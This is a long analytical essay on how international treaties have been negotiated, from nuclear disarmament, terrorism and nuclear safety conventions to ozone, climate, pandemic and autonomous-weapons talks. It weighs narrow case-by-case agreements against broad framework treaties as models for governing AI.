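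The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan was useless without the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949. Baruch's changes may not have decided the outcome, because the original scheme also depended on cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union, as Los Alamos National Laboratory points out.

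The Baruch Plan was both comprehensive and detailed. It set out who would own the uranium, which activities were dangerous and how cheating would be punished. Its failure is evidence against rivals trying to settle a whole subject at once, but not against agreeing on a principle first.

### Eight principles for disarmament

The United States and the Soviet Union came closer to principle-first drafting in 1961. John McCloy, an adviser to President Kennedy, and Valerian Zorin, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, met in Washington, Moscow and New York between June and September, according to their governments' letter to the United Nations. On 20 September they published eight agreed principles for future negotiations.

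The aim of the *McCloy-Zorin Accords* (1961), as reproduced by the London Nuclear Warfare Tribunal, was a programme to ensure that "disarmament is general and complete". States would keep only the forces they needed for internal order and for a UN peace force. They would disarm in stages, under strict international control, and no state was to gain a military advantage along the way.

NZPA-Reuter's *Agreement On Aim Of Arms Talks* reported that diplomats at the UN considered the statement a major breakthrough, although the two governments still could not agree on how to resume disarmament talks or who should take part. The American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, told a colleague in a call that the text was "not a disarmament agreement or plan" but a statement of principles to take into account later, according to the notes to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Mission to the United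 Nations*.

The principles didn't stop nuclear testing that autumn. The Soviet Union had resumed tests on 1 September, during the talks, and in October it exploded the largest bomb any country has ever tested.

McCloy and Zorin had also disagreed over a sentence about inspection. Suppose a country with 1,000 missiles agreed to cut them to 700. The Soviet Union would let inspectors watch the 300 being destroyed. The United States also wanted inspectors to check that only 700 remained, which Soviet officials regarded as a licence to spy. McCloy dropped the sentence from the joint statement and set out the American position in a separate letter, so both governments could endorse "strict" control without agreeing on what inspectors would be allowed to see.

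The Soviet Union submitted a detailed proposal to a new disarmament committee in Geneva on 15 March 1962, and the United States submitted its own on 18 April, according to the committee's report to the United Nations. The first stage of the Soviet draft would have eliminated foreign military bases and all missiles, aircraft and ships for delivering nuclear weapons. The American outline began with a 30 per cent cut. Each government could say that its own plan followed the agreed principles and that the other plan would give its rival an advantage. Neither proposal became a treaty.

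### What the smaller steps achieved

The same two governments reached three narrower agreements between 1963 and 1968.

| Agreement | What it achieved | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline (June 1963) | A direct link between Washington and Moscow | Any limit on weapons, and any duty to use the link |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (August 1963) | An end to American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Underground tests, and all tests by France and China, which did not join |
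| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | A promise by members without nuclear weapons not to acquire them, with inspections of their civilian nuclear material | The arsenals of the five existing nuclear powers, and countries that refused to join |

The hotline followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to arrive. The two sides did not define which emergencies it was for, just as Washington and Beijing have not defined "incident" for their AI channel. Leaders still used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 to explain what their forces were doing.

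The partial test ban came out of talks that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had held since 1958 on banning all nuclear tests. Underground explosions were hard to tell apart from earthquakes without visiting the site, and by early 1963 the Americans wanted seven inspections a year while the Soviets offered three. Governments could detect tests in the atmosphere from far away, so a ban on those did not need inspectors.

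The ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the United States and the Soviet Union moved their testing underground, and each carried out more tests after the ban than before it. States did not adopt a treaty against all nuclear tests until 1996, and it has never entered into force.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has been more successful. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, written by a group that wants to ban superintelligent AI, notes that the NPT has 191 parties and is generally credited with limiting the number of nuclear states. But India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining the NPT, and North Korea acquired them after announcing that it had left.

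### The promise in Article VI

Countries without nuclear weapons wanted something in return for renouncing them. Part of what they got was Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which every member undertakes to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on an early end to the nuclear arms race, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament. The aim that McCloy and Zorin had announced in 1961 became part of a binding treaty, but only as a duty to negotiate.

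The world had fewer than 40,000 nuclear warheads in 1968, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, and about 70,000 in 1986. The number has since fallen to roughly 12,000, mostly through American and Soviet or Russian cuts, some of them under treaties between the two countries. Officials can cite those treaties as results of Article VI, but it is hard to tell how much the article contributed, since both governments also had other reasons to cut, including the cost of the weapons and the end of the Cold War. The two governments have never concluded a treaty on general and complete disarmament.

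The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that states must negotiate on nuclear disarmament and bring the talks to a conclusion. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear bombs, sued Britain for failing to do so. The court ruled two years later that it could not hear the case, because the two governments had no legal dispute when the Marshall Islands filed it. In 2017 other frustrated governments wrote a treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no country that has them has joined.

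The three agreements look like the series of small bargains that Schelling recommended, but the largest bargain never followed. A government that accepts a narrow AI rule in return for a promise to negotiate a broad one later risks the same outcome. It could reduce this risk by making its own duties expire if the later talks fail, but both sides might then lose the narrow rule.

### Agreeing on terrorist acts

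States have also written many treaties against terrorism without agreeing on what terrorism is. They tried to define it in a 1937 League of Nations convention, but only India ratified the convention. From 1963, they wrote treaties on particular acts instead.

The Hague Convention of 1970, for example, covers hijacking. It applies to anyone on board an aircraft in flight who unlawfully seizes it by force or threat. Member states must make this a serious crime, and a state that finds a suspected hijacker on its territory must either extradite him or submit his case to its own prosecutors. The convention treats someone who hijacks an airliner for ransom like someone who does it for a political cause, so governments didn't have to agree on which causes were just.

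States used much the same method in treaties on attacks on diplomats (1973), hostage-taking (1979) and bombings (1997). The United Nations' *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee established by General Assembly resolution 51/210* (2013) contains the draft comprehensive convention, whose preamble lists sixteen such treaties, protocols and amendments up to 2005.

Treaties on specific acts can leave gaps. The bombings convention covers explosives and devices that release poison or radiation, but not ordinary guns. If a gunman shot shoppers in a market and took no hostages, none of the conventions on hijacking, hostages or bombing would apply. Governments could still prosecute him for murder and use their ordinary extradition treaties, which partly fills the gap.

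The General Assembly took up terrorism in general in 1972, under a long title that the 2026 edition of the United Nations' *Measures to eliminate international terrorism* reproduces. The first half of the title was about preventing terrorism, and the second half called for a study of causes such as "misery, frustration, grievance and despair". The title covered the concerns of both governments that wanted to suppress terrorists and governments that sympathised with some of them. The Assembly shortened it in 1991, but the disagreement remained.

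### The draft that stalled

India proposed a comprehensive convention on international terrorism in 1996, and diplomats have been working on the text since 2000. Article 2 of the draft defines the offence as unlawfully and intentionally causing death, serious injury or serious damage in order to intimidate a population or to compel a government or international organisation to do something.

The main dispute has been over Article 3, which exempts some acts in armed conflicts and some acts by soldiers. In 2002 the official coordinating the talks circulated one version, and the Organization of the Islamic Conference (now the Organization of Islamic Cooperation), a group of mainly Muslim states, proposed another.

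| Point in dispute | Coordinator's text | Islamic Conference's text |
|---|---|---|
| Who is exempt during an armed conflict | "armed forces" | "the parties", including under "foreign occupation" |
| Which official acts by a state's military are exempt | Those that other rules of international law govern | Those "in conformity with international law" |

Suppose an armed group ambushes a patrol from an army occupying its country. The group would clearly be exempt under the second text, because it is a party to the conflict. Under the first, lawyers would have to decide whether it counted as "armed forces" under the law of war. Or suppose soldiers on official duty in peacetime shoot peaceful protesters to frighten everyone else. The first text would probably exempt them, since human rights law already governs the shooting, but the second would not, because the shooting was unlawful. Both texts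 allow exempt acts to be prosecuted under other laws.

The disagreement is partly about who would be called a terrorist. According to *UNGA again urges adoption of terrorism convention proposed by India*, a report from the Indian news outlet Prokerala, opposition comes from Pakistan and other countries that excuse some terrorists as "freedom fighters". Many of the opposing governments see themselves as defending people under foreign occupation, who have a right to self-determination.

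The coordinator explained in 2013 that much of Article 3 repeated language from the conventions on bombings and nuclear terrorism. Governments had therefore accepted nearly the same exemptions for two kinds of attack, in 1997 and 2005, but would not accept them for terrorism in general. A badly drawn exemption in a treaty on bombings affects only bombings, while one in a comprehensive treaty could affect how the world judges an entire war.

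The coordinator also reported that delegations seemed to favor finishing the convention but were reluctant to take the decisive steps. The talks have made little progress since. The 2025 edition of the United Nations' *Measures to eliminate international terrorism* reports that the working group met twice in 2025, and that a number of delegations thought it might be premature to begin treaty negotiations while states still disagreed on key concepts.

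On 1 July 2026 the General Assembly voted 140 to 3 for a long counter-terrorism resolution that again called on states to make every effort to conclude the draft convention (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts Text Affirming UN Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy*). Saul (2026), in *A House Divided*, explains that diplomats could not agree on changes to the resolution and carried over their 2023 text, so the call shows little new support for the convention. The UN's legal committee debated the subject again from 5 to 7 October 2026, with the convention still unfinished.

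### A principle made out of cases

The committee that would later negotiate the comprehensive convention first produced a treaty that combined both methods. In 1998 the General Assembly asked it for a convention on terrorist financing to supplement the existing ones, after an initiative by France and other Group of Eight members, according to the US Congress. The Assembly adopted the convention in December 1999.

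Article 2 of the *International Convention for the Suppression of the Financing of Terrorism* makes it a crime to provide or collect money for two kinds of act:

- an offence under any of the treaties listed in an annex, which then numbered nine
- any other act intended to kill or seriously injure a civilian, or someone else taking no active part in an armed conflict, if its purpose is to intimidate a population or to compel a government or an international organisation.

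If a woman knowingly pays for a hijacking, prosecutors can use the first part without proving that the hijackers wanted to intimidate anybody. If she pays the gunman who attacks the market, they can use the second part, even though no earlier treaty covers his attack. The drafters had a list of agreed cases and added a general clause for similar acts that the list missed.

The list is also adjustable. A state that has not joined one of the annexed treaties can declare that the list excludes that treaty in its case, and the members can add new treaties to the annex. An AI treaty could use the same method and make it an offence to supply computing power for any act that earlier AI agreements prohibit. It could add a general clause for similar acts once there were enough of these agreements to show what "similar" meant.

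The general part of the financing convention, the second part of Article 2, did not end the argument over whether armed struggle against foreign occupation is terrorism. Jordan, Egypt and Syria declared that such struggle was not terrorism under the convention, and other governments objected. Those three could still join the convention despite the disagreement, while the dispute over the comprehensive convention has left states with no treaty to join. The provision is also easier to accept because it covers attacks on civilians and others who are not fighting, so it avoids the question of whether an ambush on an occupying army is terrorism.

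### After Chernobyl

A reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. By then, other European governments had lost two days they could have used to warn people or check food and milk.

By 26 September, five months after the accident, states had adopted two conventions at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The first, which entered into force on 27 October, requires governments to give early notice of a nuclear accident that could spread radiation across a border. The second covers assistance to countries that ask for it.

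The notification duty is narrow, but applying it takes judgment. A government must report an accident when the release "could be of radiological safety significance" for another state, and the convention sets no numerical threshold for that. The convention is much more detailed about the contents of the report, which should include the accident's time, exact location and likely cause. The duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, although governments may report those voluntarily.

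The drafters could work quickly because the IAEA had already published non-binding guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. Before Chernobyl, governments had been content to leave them as guidelines. The accident gave governments a reason to turn the guidelines into law, and having a text ready let them do it before the urgency faded. Officials who want a rule on reporting AI incidents could similarly draft one now, even if their governments will not sign it until something goes badly wrong.

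The broader Convention on Nuclear Safety took much longer. States adopted it in June 1994, eight years after the Chernobyl accident, and it entered into force in 1996. It covers the siting, design and operation of civil nuclear power plants on land, mostly through general duties. Governments report on their own plants and review one another's reports, and the convention has no penalties. Here a broad agreement did follow the narrow ones, which did not happen with nuclear disarmament or terrorism.

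### Was it the order of drafting?

Even if narrow agreements have succeeded more often in these histories, that would not by itself show that states should start with narrow cases. Researchers call this a selection problem, because a method that governments use mainly on easy subjects will seem to work better even when it makes no difference.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose negotiators succeed on 80 per cent of easy subjects and 20 per cent of hard ones with either method. They make 100 attempts with each but use case-first drafting mostly on easy subjects.

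| Method | Easy subjects | Hard subjects | Agreements reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-first | 80 | 20 | 64 + 4 = 68 |
| Principle-first | 20 | 80 | 16 + 16 = 32 |

Case-first drafting has more than twice as many successes, although the method had no effect on any of them. The real record might be distorted in the same way. A communications link is easier to accept than the abolition of armies, regardless of the order in which diplomats discuss them.

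Comparing attempts on the same subject is more useful. In August 1962, the United States and Britain offered the Soviet Union two draft test bans, one covering all tests and one exempting underground tests. Moscow rejected both, but a year later it accepted a ban much like the second. By then the Cuban crisis had frightened Washington and Moscow, and the Soviet Union had completed a large series of tests. The narrow text succeeded only after these changes, but the comprehensive one could not have succeeded even then.

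Crises do not explain everything either, since the attacks of 11 September 2001 helped the narrow terrorist financing convention much more than the broad comprehensive convention. Only four countries had ratified the financing convention before the attacks. Within weeks, the Security Council ordered all states to make terrorist financing a crime and urged them to join the convention, which now has about 190 parties. Diplomats also tried to finish the comprehensive convention that autumn, but they could not agree on the exemptions.

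After the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima, Japan, Switzerland proposed a stricter rule on reactor design for the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The members adopted a non-binding declaration instead. A serious accident had again drawn attention to the subject, but the proposed rule might have required expensive changes to existing plants, whereas the duty to report accidents had required very little until one happened.

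These comparisons support a narrow scope more than they support any particular order of drafting. Negotiators began with a comprehensive test ban and then narrowed it. The 1962 American outline for general disarmament already included rapid communications between heads of government, the idea behind the hotline. The disarmament committee in Geneva, which had set out to negotiate general disarmament, later negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The General Assembly had given it five principles for that treaty in 1965, so even this partial step in one sense started from principles, but its subject was narrow enough for them to be useful.

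Failed narrow proposals are also easy to overlook. Historians write about the Baruch Plan because so much depended on it, but few people remember a minor draft that a committee dropped after one meeting. If there were many such drafts, narrow proposals succeed less often than these examples suggest.

A count of successes also treats every treaty as equally valuable. The Baruch Plan might have prevented the nuclear arms race if it had worked, while the hotline only made the race a little safer. If a government thought that a comprehensive AI treaty had a one-in-twenty chance of success and would do a hundred times as much good as an incident channel, it could reasonably work on the treaty even if the channel were certain to succeed. But it would have to choose only if work on one reduced the chances of the other.

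## Do broad framework treaties grow into detailed ones?

Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges its members to negotiate on disarmament, but they have never agreed on the general disarmament treaty it mentions. A framework convention should make it easier to reach a detailed treaty, because its members meet regularly and can adopt protocols when they are ready. The conventions on ozone, climate change and biodiversity have all led to more detailed treaties. Governments took two and a half years to agree on the first ozone protocol and much longer to agree on the first climate and biodiversity protocols. Most of the difference seems to come from the subjects rather than the form of the treaties.

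### Measuring the delay

Villalobos and Maas measure the time between a framework convention's entry into force and that of a later treaty under it. Under the climate convention, the gap was 11 years for the Kyoto Protocol and 22 for the Paris Agreement. Under the biodiversity convention, it was 10 years for the Cartagena Protocol and 21 for the Nagoya Protocol. They give four months for ozone, although the two treaties entered into force a little over three months apart, on 22 September 1988 and 1 January 1989.

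| Framework convention | Later treaty | Years between adoptions | Years between entries into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | Montreal Protocol (1987) | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| UN climate convention, or UNFCCC (1992) | Kyoto Protocol (1997) | 5.6 | 10.9 |
| UN climate convention, or UNFCCC (1992) | Paris Agreement (2015) | 23.6 | 22.6 |
| Convention on Biological Diversity (1992) | Cartagena Protocol (2000) | 7.7 | 9.7 |
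| Convention on Biological Diversity (1992) | Nagoya Protocol (2010) | 18.4 | 20.8 |

The ozone gap looks so short partly because the Vienna Convention took three and a half years to enter into force, and by then diplomats had already finished the Montreal Protocol. The time between adoptions is a better measure of how long governments needed to agree. By that measure, ozone still has the shortest gap, but Kyoto's shrinks by almost half.

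Much of Kyoto's remaining delay came from ratification. The protocol could not enter into force until developed countries that together produced at least 55 per cent of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had joined. After the United States rejected it in 2001, the others could not reach that share without Russia, which ratified in November 2004.

The dates also weaken the common explanation that the ozone success came from the Vienna Convention's permanent institutions. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987, but the convention's conference of the parties first met in April 1989. The convention gave the protocol's negotiators a mandate and a legal framework, but they worked under the UN Environment Programme, following a resolution that the Vienna conference had passed alongside the convention.

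### Why ozone was easier

The Montreal Protocol limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1985 governments had settled for a convention without any such limit because they could not agree on one. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban CFCs in most spray cans, while the European Community wanted to cap production capacity. Each side had proposed roughly what it was already doing at home.

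Two months later, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The discovery raised alarm, but researchers had not yet proved that CFCs were the cause when governments adopted the protocol in September 1987. Stronger evidence followed within months. In 1990 the members replaced their original target, a 50 percent cut by the end of the century, with a complete phase-out by 2000.

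Industry was also easier to persuade. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes in about five years if there were a market for them, which a ban would create. By contrast, every country emits carbon dioxide, from sources such as power stations, cars, steelworks and cleared forests, and in 1997 most people who burned fossil fuels had no cheap substitute.

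The Montreal Protocol also made it costly to stay out. Within a year of its entry into force, members had to stop importing CFCs from countries that had not joined, so an outsider that built a CFC factory would lose most of its foreign customers. Developing countries could delay their cuts by ten years, and from 1990 a fund helped to pay for them. When the protocol entered into force, its 29 member states and the European Community accounted for 82 per cent of the world's CFC consumption, according to Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*

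Nobody can say how much each of these advantages contributed, because they arrived at about the same time. But governments could have written the trade ban, the delay for poorer countries and the fund into a single treaty without first adopting a framework convention.

### Climate and biodiversity

The climate treaties became more specific without becoming steadily more demanding. Nearly every state belongs to the 1992 convention, but the Kyoto Protocol set emission limits only for developed countries, and the first limits covered only 2008 to 2012 (Morgenstern 2009, *One, Two or One and a Half Protocols?*). Before the protocol was adopted, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against accepting limits unless developing countries accepted some too.

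The Paris Agreement removed that obstacle by letting every country choose its own target. Members must submit a new target every five years and report on their progress, but they have no legal duty to meet their targets. The agreement entered into force less than a year after its adoption, because governments gave up little by joining. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now about 60 per cent higher than in 1990.

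Some researchers cited by Villalobos and Maas blame the slow reduction in emissions at least partly on the 1992 convention's lack of concrete duties. This criticism assumes that stricter duties were possible. American negotiators had insisted on keeping binding targets out of the convention, so a stricter treaty may not have included the United States, then the largest emitter.

In the biodiversity talks, countries agreed on detailed rules mainly for peripheral issues. The Cartagena Protocol covers the movement of living genetically modified organisms across borders. The Nagoya Protocol covers access to genetic resources, such as a plant that a drug company wants to study, and requires users to share the benefits with the country that provided the resources. Neither deals directly with deforestation or overfishing, which do far more damage to wildlife. For those, the members have mostly relied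 on global targets that their conference adopts, but these targets lack the force of a protocol.

The 1992 convention stated the principle that countries should share these benefits fairly, but its members took another 18 years to agree on what a company must do before collecting a plant.

### Is the problem too many members?

A framework convention usually tries to attract almost every state, and many political scientists have thought that this makes its duties weak. Gilligan illustrates their reasoning with eleven countries that pollute the same sea, numbered from the one that wants the least pollution to the one that would allow the most. If all eleven vote on one limit for everybody, the sixth country's choice wins because it is in the middle. If only the first five form the treaty, the third country's choice wins, and the limit is stricter. On this view, states should start with a small,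 committed group and admit others later.

Gilligan objects that treaties rarely set the same limit for everyone. In his mathematical model, one government proposes a separate limit for each country it invites, and the treaty takes effect only if all of them accept. Members punish a cheat by going back to their old levels of pollution for a while. He gives an example with five countries. Without a treaty, four would emit 1 unit each and the fifth would emit 2.

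| Emissions | No treaty | Treaty among the four | Treaty among all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country that proposes the treaty | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Each of the three other cleaner countries | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Fifth country | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

The wider treaty is also deeper. The fifth country makes only a moderate cut, but that cut is valuable to the others, so three of them accept much lower limits in return. The proposing country keeps part of the gain and emits slightly more than it would in the smaller treaty.

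However, the fifth country would do even better by staying out while the other four made their cuts. The model prevents this by requiring every country to agree. Gilligan admits this is a limitation, since real treaties normally enter into force without some of the countries that matter, as Kyoto did without the United States. The Montreal Protocol instead used a trade ban to make staying out less attractive.

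The model also leaves out rivalry. In it, a country dislikes its neighbour's pollution but doesn't mind if the neighbour's factories have a looser limit than its own. The senators who voted against a one-sided climate treaty did object to that kind of difference. Giving countries different duties can therefore bring more of them into a treaty, as it did for ozone, or drive away a government that sees a competitor getting a better deal.

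Gilligan proved his result for an imagined negotiation, so it does not show what real treaties do. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that the trade-off exists in first trade agreements among large groups, whose members want very different things, and expect it to be absent from follow-up agreements. If the same held elsewhere, a shallow first treaty would be a poor guide to how deep later ones could go. But trading partners can withhold low tariffs from a country that refuses to go further, which is impossible with a shared benefit like a cleaner atmosphere.

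Downs, Danish and Barsoom (2000) were more sceptical in *The Transformational Model of International Regime Design: Triumph of Hope or Experience?* They examined the strategy of starting with many members and undemanding duties, in the hope that taking part will gradually change what governments want. They thought the case for this strategy rested largely on hope rather than experience.

There is more evidence on whether treaties have any effect at all. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, collected 224 studies of what particular treaties had changed and combined the results of the 82 stronger ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently did what they were meant to do, but those on the environment, human rights, war, security and the sea mostly did not. Enforcement was the only design choice that seemed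 able to improve these less successful treaties.

This finding fits the ozone case, since the trade ban was a form of enforcement. But governments may write enforcement into treaties they already mean to keep, so enforcement may be a sign of commitment as much as a cause of success. The finding is also about what treaties achieved rather than whether they grew more detailed, and a framework convention can produce many detailed protocols that achieve very little.

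### A sign of stalemate

Matz-Lück argues that states that need a framework convention have usually already reached a political stalemate. If they could agree on specific duties, they would write them down. The disagreement that forced them to be vague will still be there when they negotiate the protocol, so that negotiation will be slow and difficult too.

Governments drafting the Council of Europe's convention on national minorities could not agree on what a "national minority" was. They adopted the convention in 1994 without a definition, as *The Effect of Member States' Declarations Defining "National Minorities"* (Frowein and Bank, 1999) recounts. Several governments then declared their own definitions when they joined. Germany, for example, named the Danes, Sorbs, Frisians, and Sinti and Roma who hold German citizenship. More than thirty years after the convention was adopted, its members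 have still not agreed on a common definition.

Some advocates choose framework conventions because ordinary treaty talks have stalled. Völkerrechtsblog's *Unpacking the potentials of a framework agreement on business and human rights* recommends one on that subject because the conditions for smoothly adopting a conventional treaty seem to be missing. If governments follow such advice, they will use framework conventions for the hardest subjects. Slow progress on protocols would then be weak evidence that the form itself is at fault. The same selection problem affects comparisons of disarmament treaties.

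Even without a stalemate, governments may leave a treaty vague because they agree on a danger but don't yet know enough to choose a rule. Thompson's *Rational Design in Motion* examines whether this kind of uncertainty led states to make the climate regime as flexible as it is. Villalobos and Maas see the same advantage in flexibility for AI, because a treaty that fixed detailed rules too early could be very hard to amend. Waiting to set detailed rules helps if somebody is working to obtain the missing knowledge, but it helps much less if governments already understand the problem and disagree about who should pay.

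The ozone talks are awkward for Matz-Lück's argument, since governments were deadlocked in 1985 but overcame it in two and a half years. She could reply that they did so because of scientific discoveries and a change of mind in industry, and that few other subjects will see similar changes. A stalemate at signing shows that governments can't agree on detailed rules at that time, but how long it lasts depends on what is causing the disagreement.

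### Can meetings create agreement?

Defenders of framework conventions answer that members who meet regularly to fill in a vague treaty may refine duties they would never have discussed otherwise. Governments may also be more willing to commit because a permanent conference assures them that the others won't settle the next question without them. *New Modes of Pluralist Global Governance* (de Búrca, Keohane and Sabel, 2013) describes a form of international cooperation built on this idea, with open participation and continual revision of the rules.

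The strongest support for the idea that broad framework treaties grow into detailed ones comes from acid rain. In 1979, European and North American governments signed a convention on air pollution that crosses borders. It contained no targets, partly because West Germany and Britain resisted them. But the governments shared a network of monitoring stations, which they used to estimate how much of each country's sulphur landed on its neighbours. A country that claimed its smoke fell into the sea had to explain the measurements. In 1985, many of the members adopted a protocol to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent. The convention now has seven other protocols, on monitoring and other pollutants.

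Even here, events outside the negotiations mattered. West Germany changed sides in 1982, before the convention had entered into force, after reports that its own forests were dying. Shared measurements made the damage harder to deny, but not every polluter was willing to pay for it. Britain, whose emissions mostly blew towards Scandinavia, stayed out of the 1985 protocol.

The ozone institutions also proved useful. Panels that included engineers from industry reported which uses of CFCs companies could replace and how soon. Members already had numerical limits by then, and they tightened them accordingly under a procedure that did not require a new treaty. In both cases, officials had something specific to examine at each meeting, either a measurement or an existing target. The climate conference has met almost every year since 1995, and the Paris Agreement would probably not exist without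 it, but those meetings did not lead governments to accept binding limits for everyone.

This suggests that a framework convention is more likely to grow if it collects facts from the start. A conference that meets every year to discuss "human control" without any incidents or test results to examine could repeat the same arguments indefinitely.

### The pandemic agreement and its missing annex

The World Health Organization (WHO) is now testing whether a broad treaty can grow into a detailed one. On 20 May 2025 its member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding. They had failed to agree on one central subject, the sharing of dangerous pathogens and of the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. The agreement's article on this subject sets out only the founding principles, according to Health Policy Watch's *The Pandemic Agreement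 Is Adopted*. The negotiators left the duties of countries and companies to an annex.

The dispute predates the agreement. In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories because it feared that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines Indonesians could not afford. Governments settled that case in 2011 with an arrangement for influenza, under which vaccine makers sign contracts with WHO. The annex is meant to do something similar for every pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

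Suppose a laboratory in Kinshasa identifies a new virus and puts its genetic sequence in an international database. A company in Europe could download the sequence that evening and start designing a vaccine without handling the virus. In July 2026 Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reported that developed countries wanted users to have anonymous access to such sequences. WHO would not know which company had used the data, and the Congolese government could not be sure of receiving any doses. The two sides also had to settle what contracts the companies would sign.

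Governments had meant to present the annex to the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, in May 2026. On 1 May, WHO (2026) announced that governments needed more time. When they met again in September, they were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" and whether to exclude influenza, according to an account from the campaign group Third World Network (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*).

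The ninth meeting ended on 13 November 2026 with "significant progress" but no finished text, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). As of December 2026, the annex is still unfinished. Three more rounds are due in January, February and March 2027, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target.

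The delay holds up the whole agreement, because no country can ratify it until governments have negotiated the pathogen-sharing system. Deutschlandfunk's *WHO-Chef Tedros fordert Ratifizierung von Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reported this on 2 November, during an Ebola epidemic in Congo, when WHO's director-general urged governments to finish the work. An ordinary framework convention would already be open for ratification, and states could be carrying out the parts they had agreed on.

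Developing countries have a good reason to prefer this arrangement. Under an ordinary framework convention, they might have ratified a duty to share pathogens and then waited for the benefits as long as the non-nuclear states have waited for disarmament. Linking the annex to the agreement protects them from that and gives wealthy governments that want the rest of the text a reason to keep negotiating. But it also delays every other provision, including those that nobody opposes any longer.

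Villalobos and Maas suggest that an AI convention could name the protocols its members must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. WHO's members had both a named subject and a deadline. They have met nine times in sixteen months, so the mandate has kept them working, but it did not specify how to divide the vaccines.

If the Assembly adopts the annex in May 2027, governments will have taken two years to add the detail. The Montreal Protocol took slightly longer, and the similar bargain in the Nagoya Protocol took 18 years. Once the annex was adopted, 60 governments would have to ratify the agreement before it entered into force.

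## What do the talks on autonomous weapons show?

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is another framework convention that has grown by adding protocols. Its 128 member states normally decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol. They banned blinding lasers in 1995 but could not agree to ban landmines or cluster munitions, and some of them wrote separate treaties on those weapons instead. Since 2014 they have discussed weapons that choose their own targets, and in November 2026 they extended the talks by two years. The general principles they adopted during these talks may have slowed progress, but the consensus rule and the military value of the weapons probably explain more of the delay.

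### One weapon at a time

States adopted the convention in 1980 to prohibit or restrict conventional weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. The convention itself is short and bans no weapons. Its first three protocols, adopted the same day, cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, and incendiary weapons. A state must accept at least two protocols when it joins, so every member takes on some specific duties.

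The 1995 protocol bans laser weapons that are specifically designed to blind people permanently. Its drafters defined permanent blindness partly by a score on an ordinary eye chart. An army may still use a laser to guide bombs or measure distances, even if the laser accidentally blinds someone. Governments gave up little by agreeing to the ban, because few armies had blinding lasers and none depended on them.

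Landmines were much harder to ban, because many armies used them to defend borders and bases. In 1996 the members tightened the protocol on mines but did not ban anti-personnel mines, the kind that a person sets off. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside the convention. At the final talks, in Oslo in September 1997, a two-thirds majority could adopt the text. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and withdrew when the other governments refused. In December, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa, but the United States, Russia and China never joined.

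Something similar happened with cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. CCW members could not agree in 2006 to negotiate a ban, so Norway started separate talks that produced a treaty in 2008. The United States, Russia and China also stayed out of that treaty. CCW members kept working on a weaker protocol, with United States support. Dozens of governments rejected it in 2011 because they feared it would make weapons banned by the 2008 treaty look acceptable. The consensus rule can therefore stop a weak agreement as well as a strong one.

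The landmine treaty may have influenced countries that never joined. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) notes that the United States gradually stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpile, although in 2024 it agreed to supply some to Ukraine. But Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, have left the treaty since 2025 because they think they may need mines again.

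### From eleven principles to a draft

Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each strike. A drone whose pilot chooses every target is not autonomous. CCW members agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and held informal expert meetings each year from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) took over the discussions in 2017.

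In 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles, none of which bans a weapon. They affirmed that international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that people remain responsible for using them because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. They also agreed that governments should review new weapons for legality, guard against terrorists acquiring them, and avoid describing machines as if they were human.

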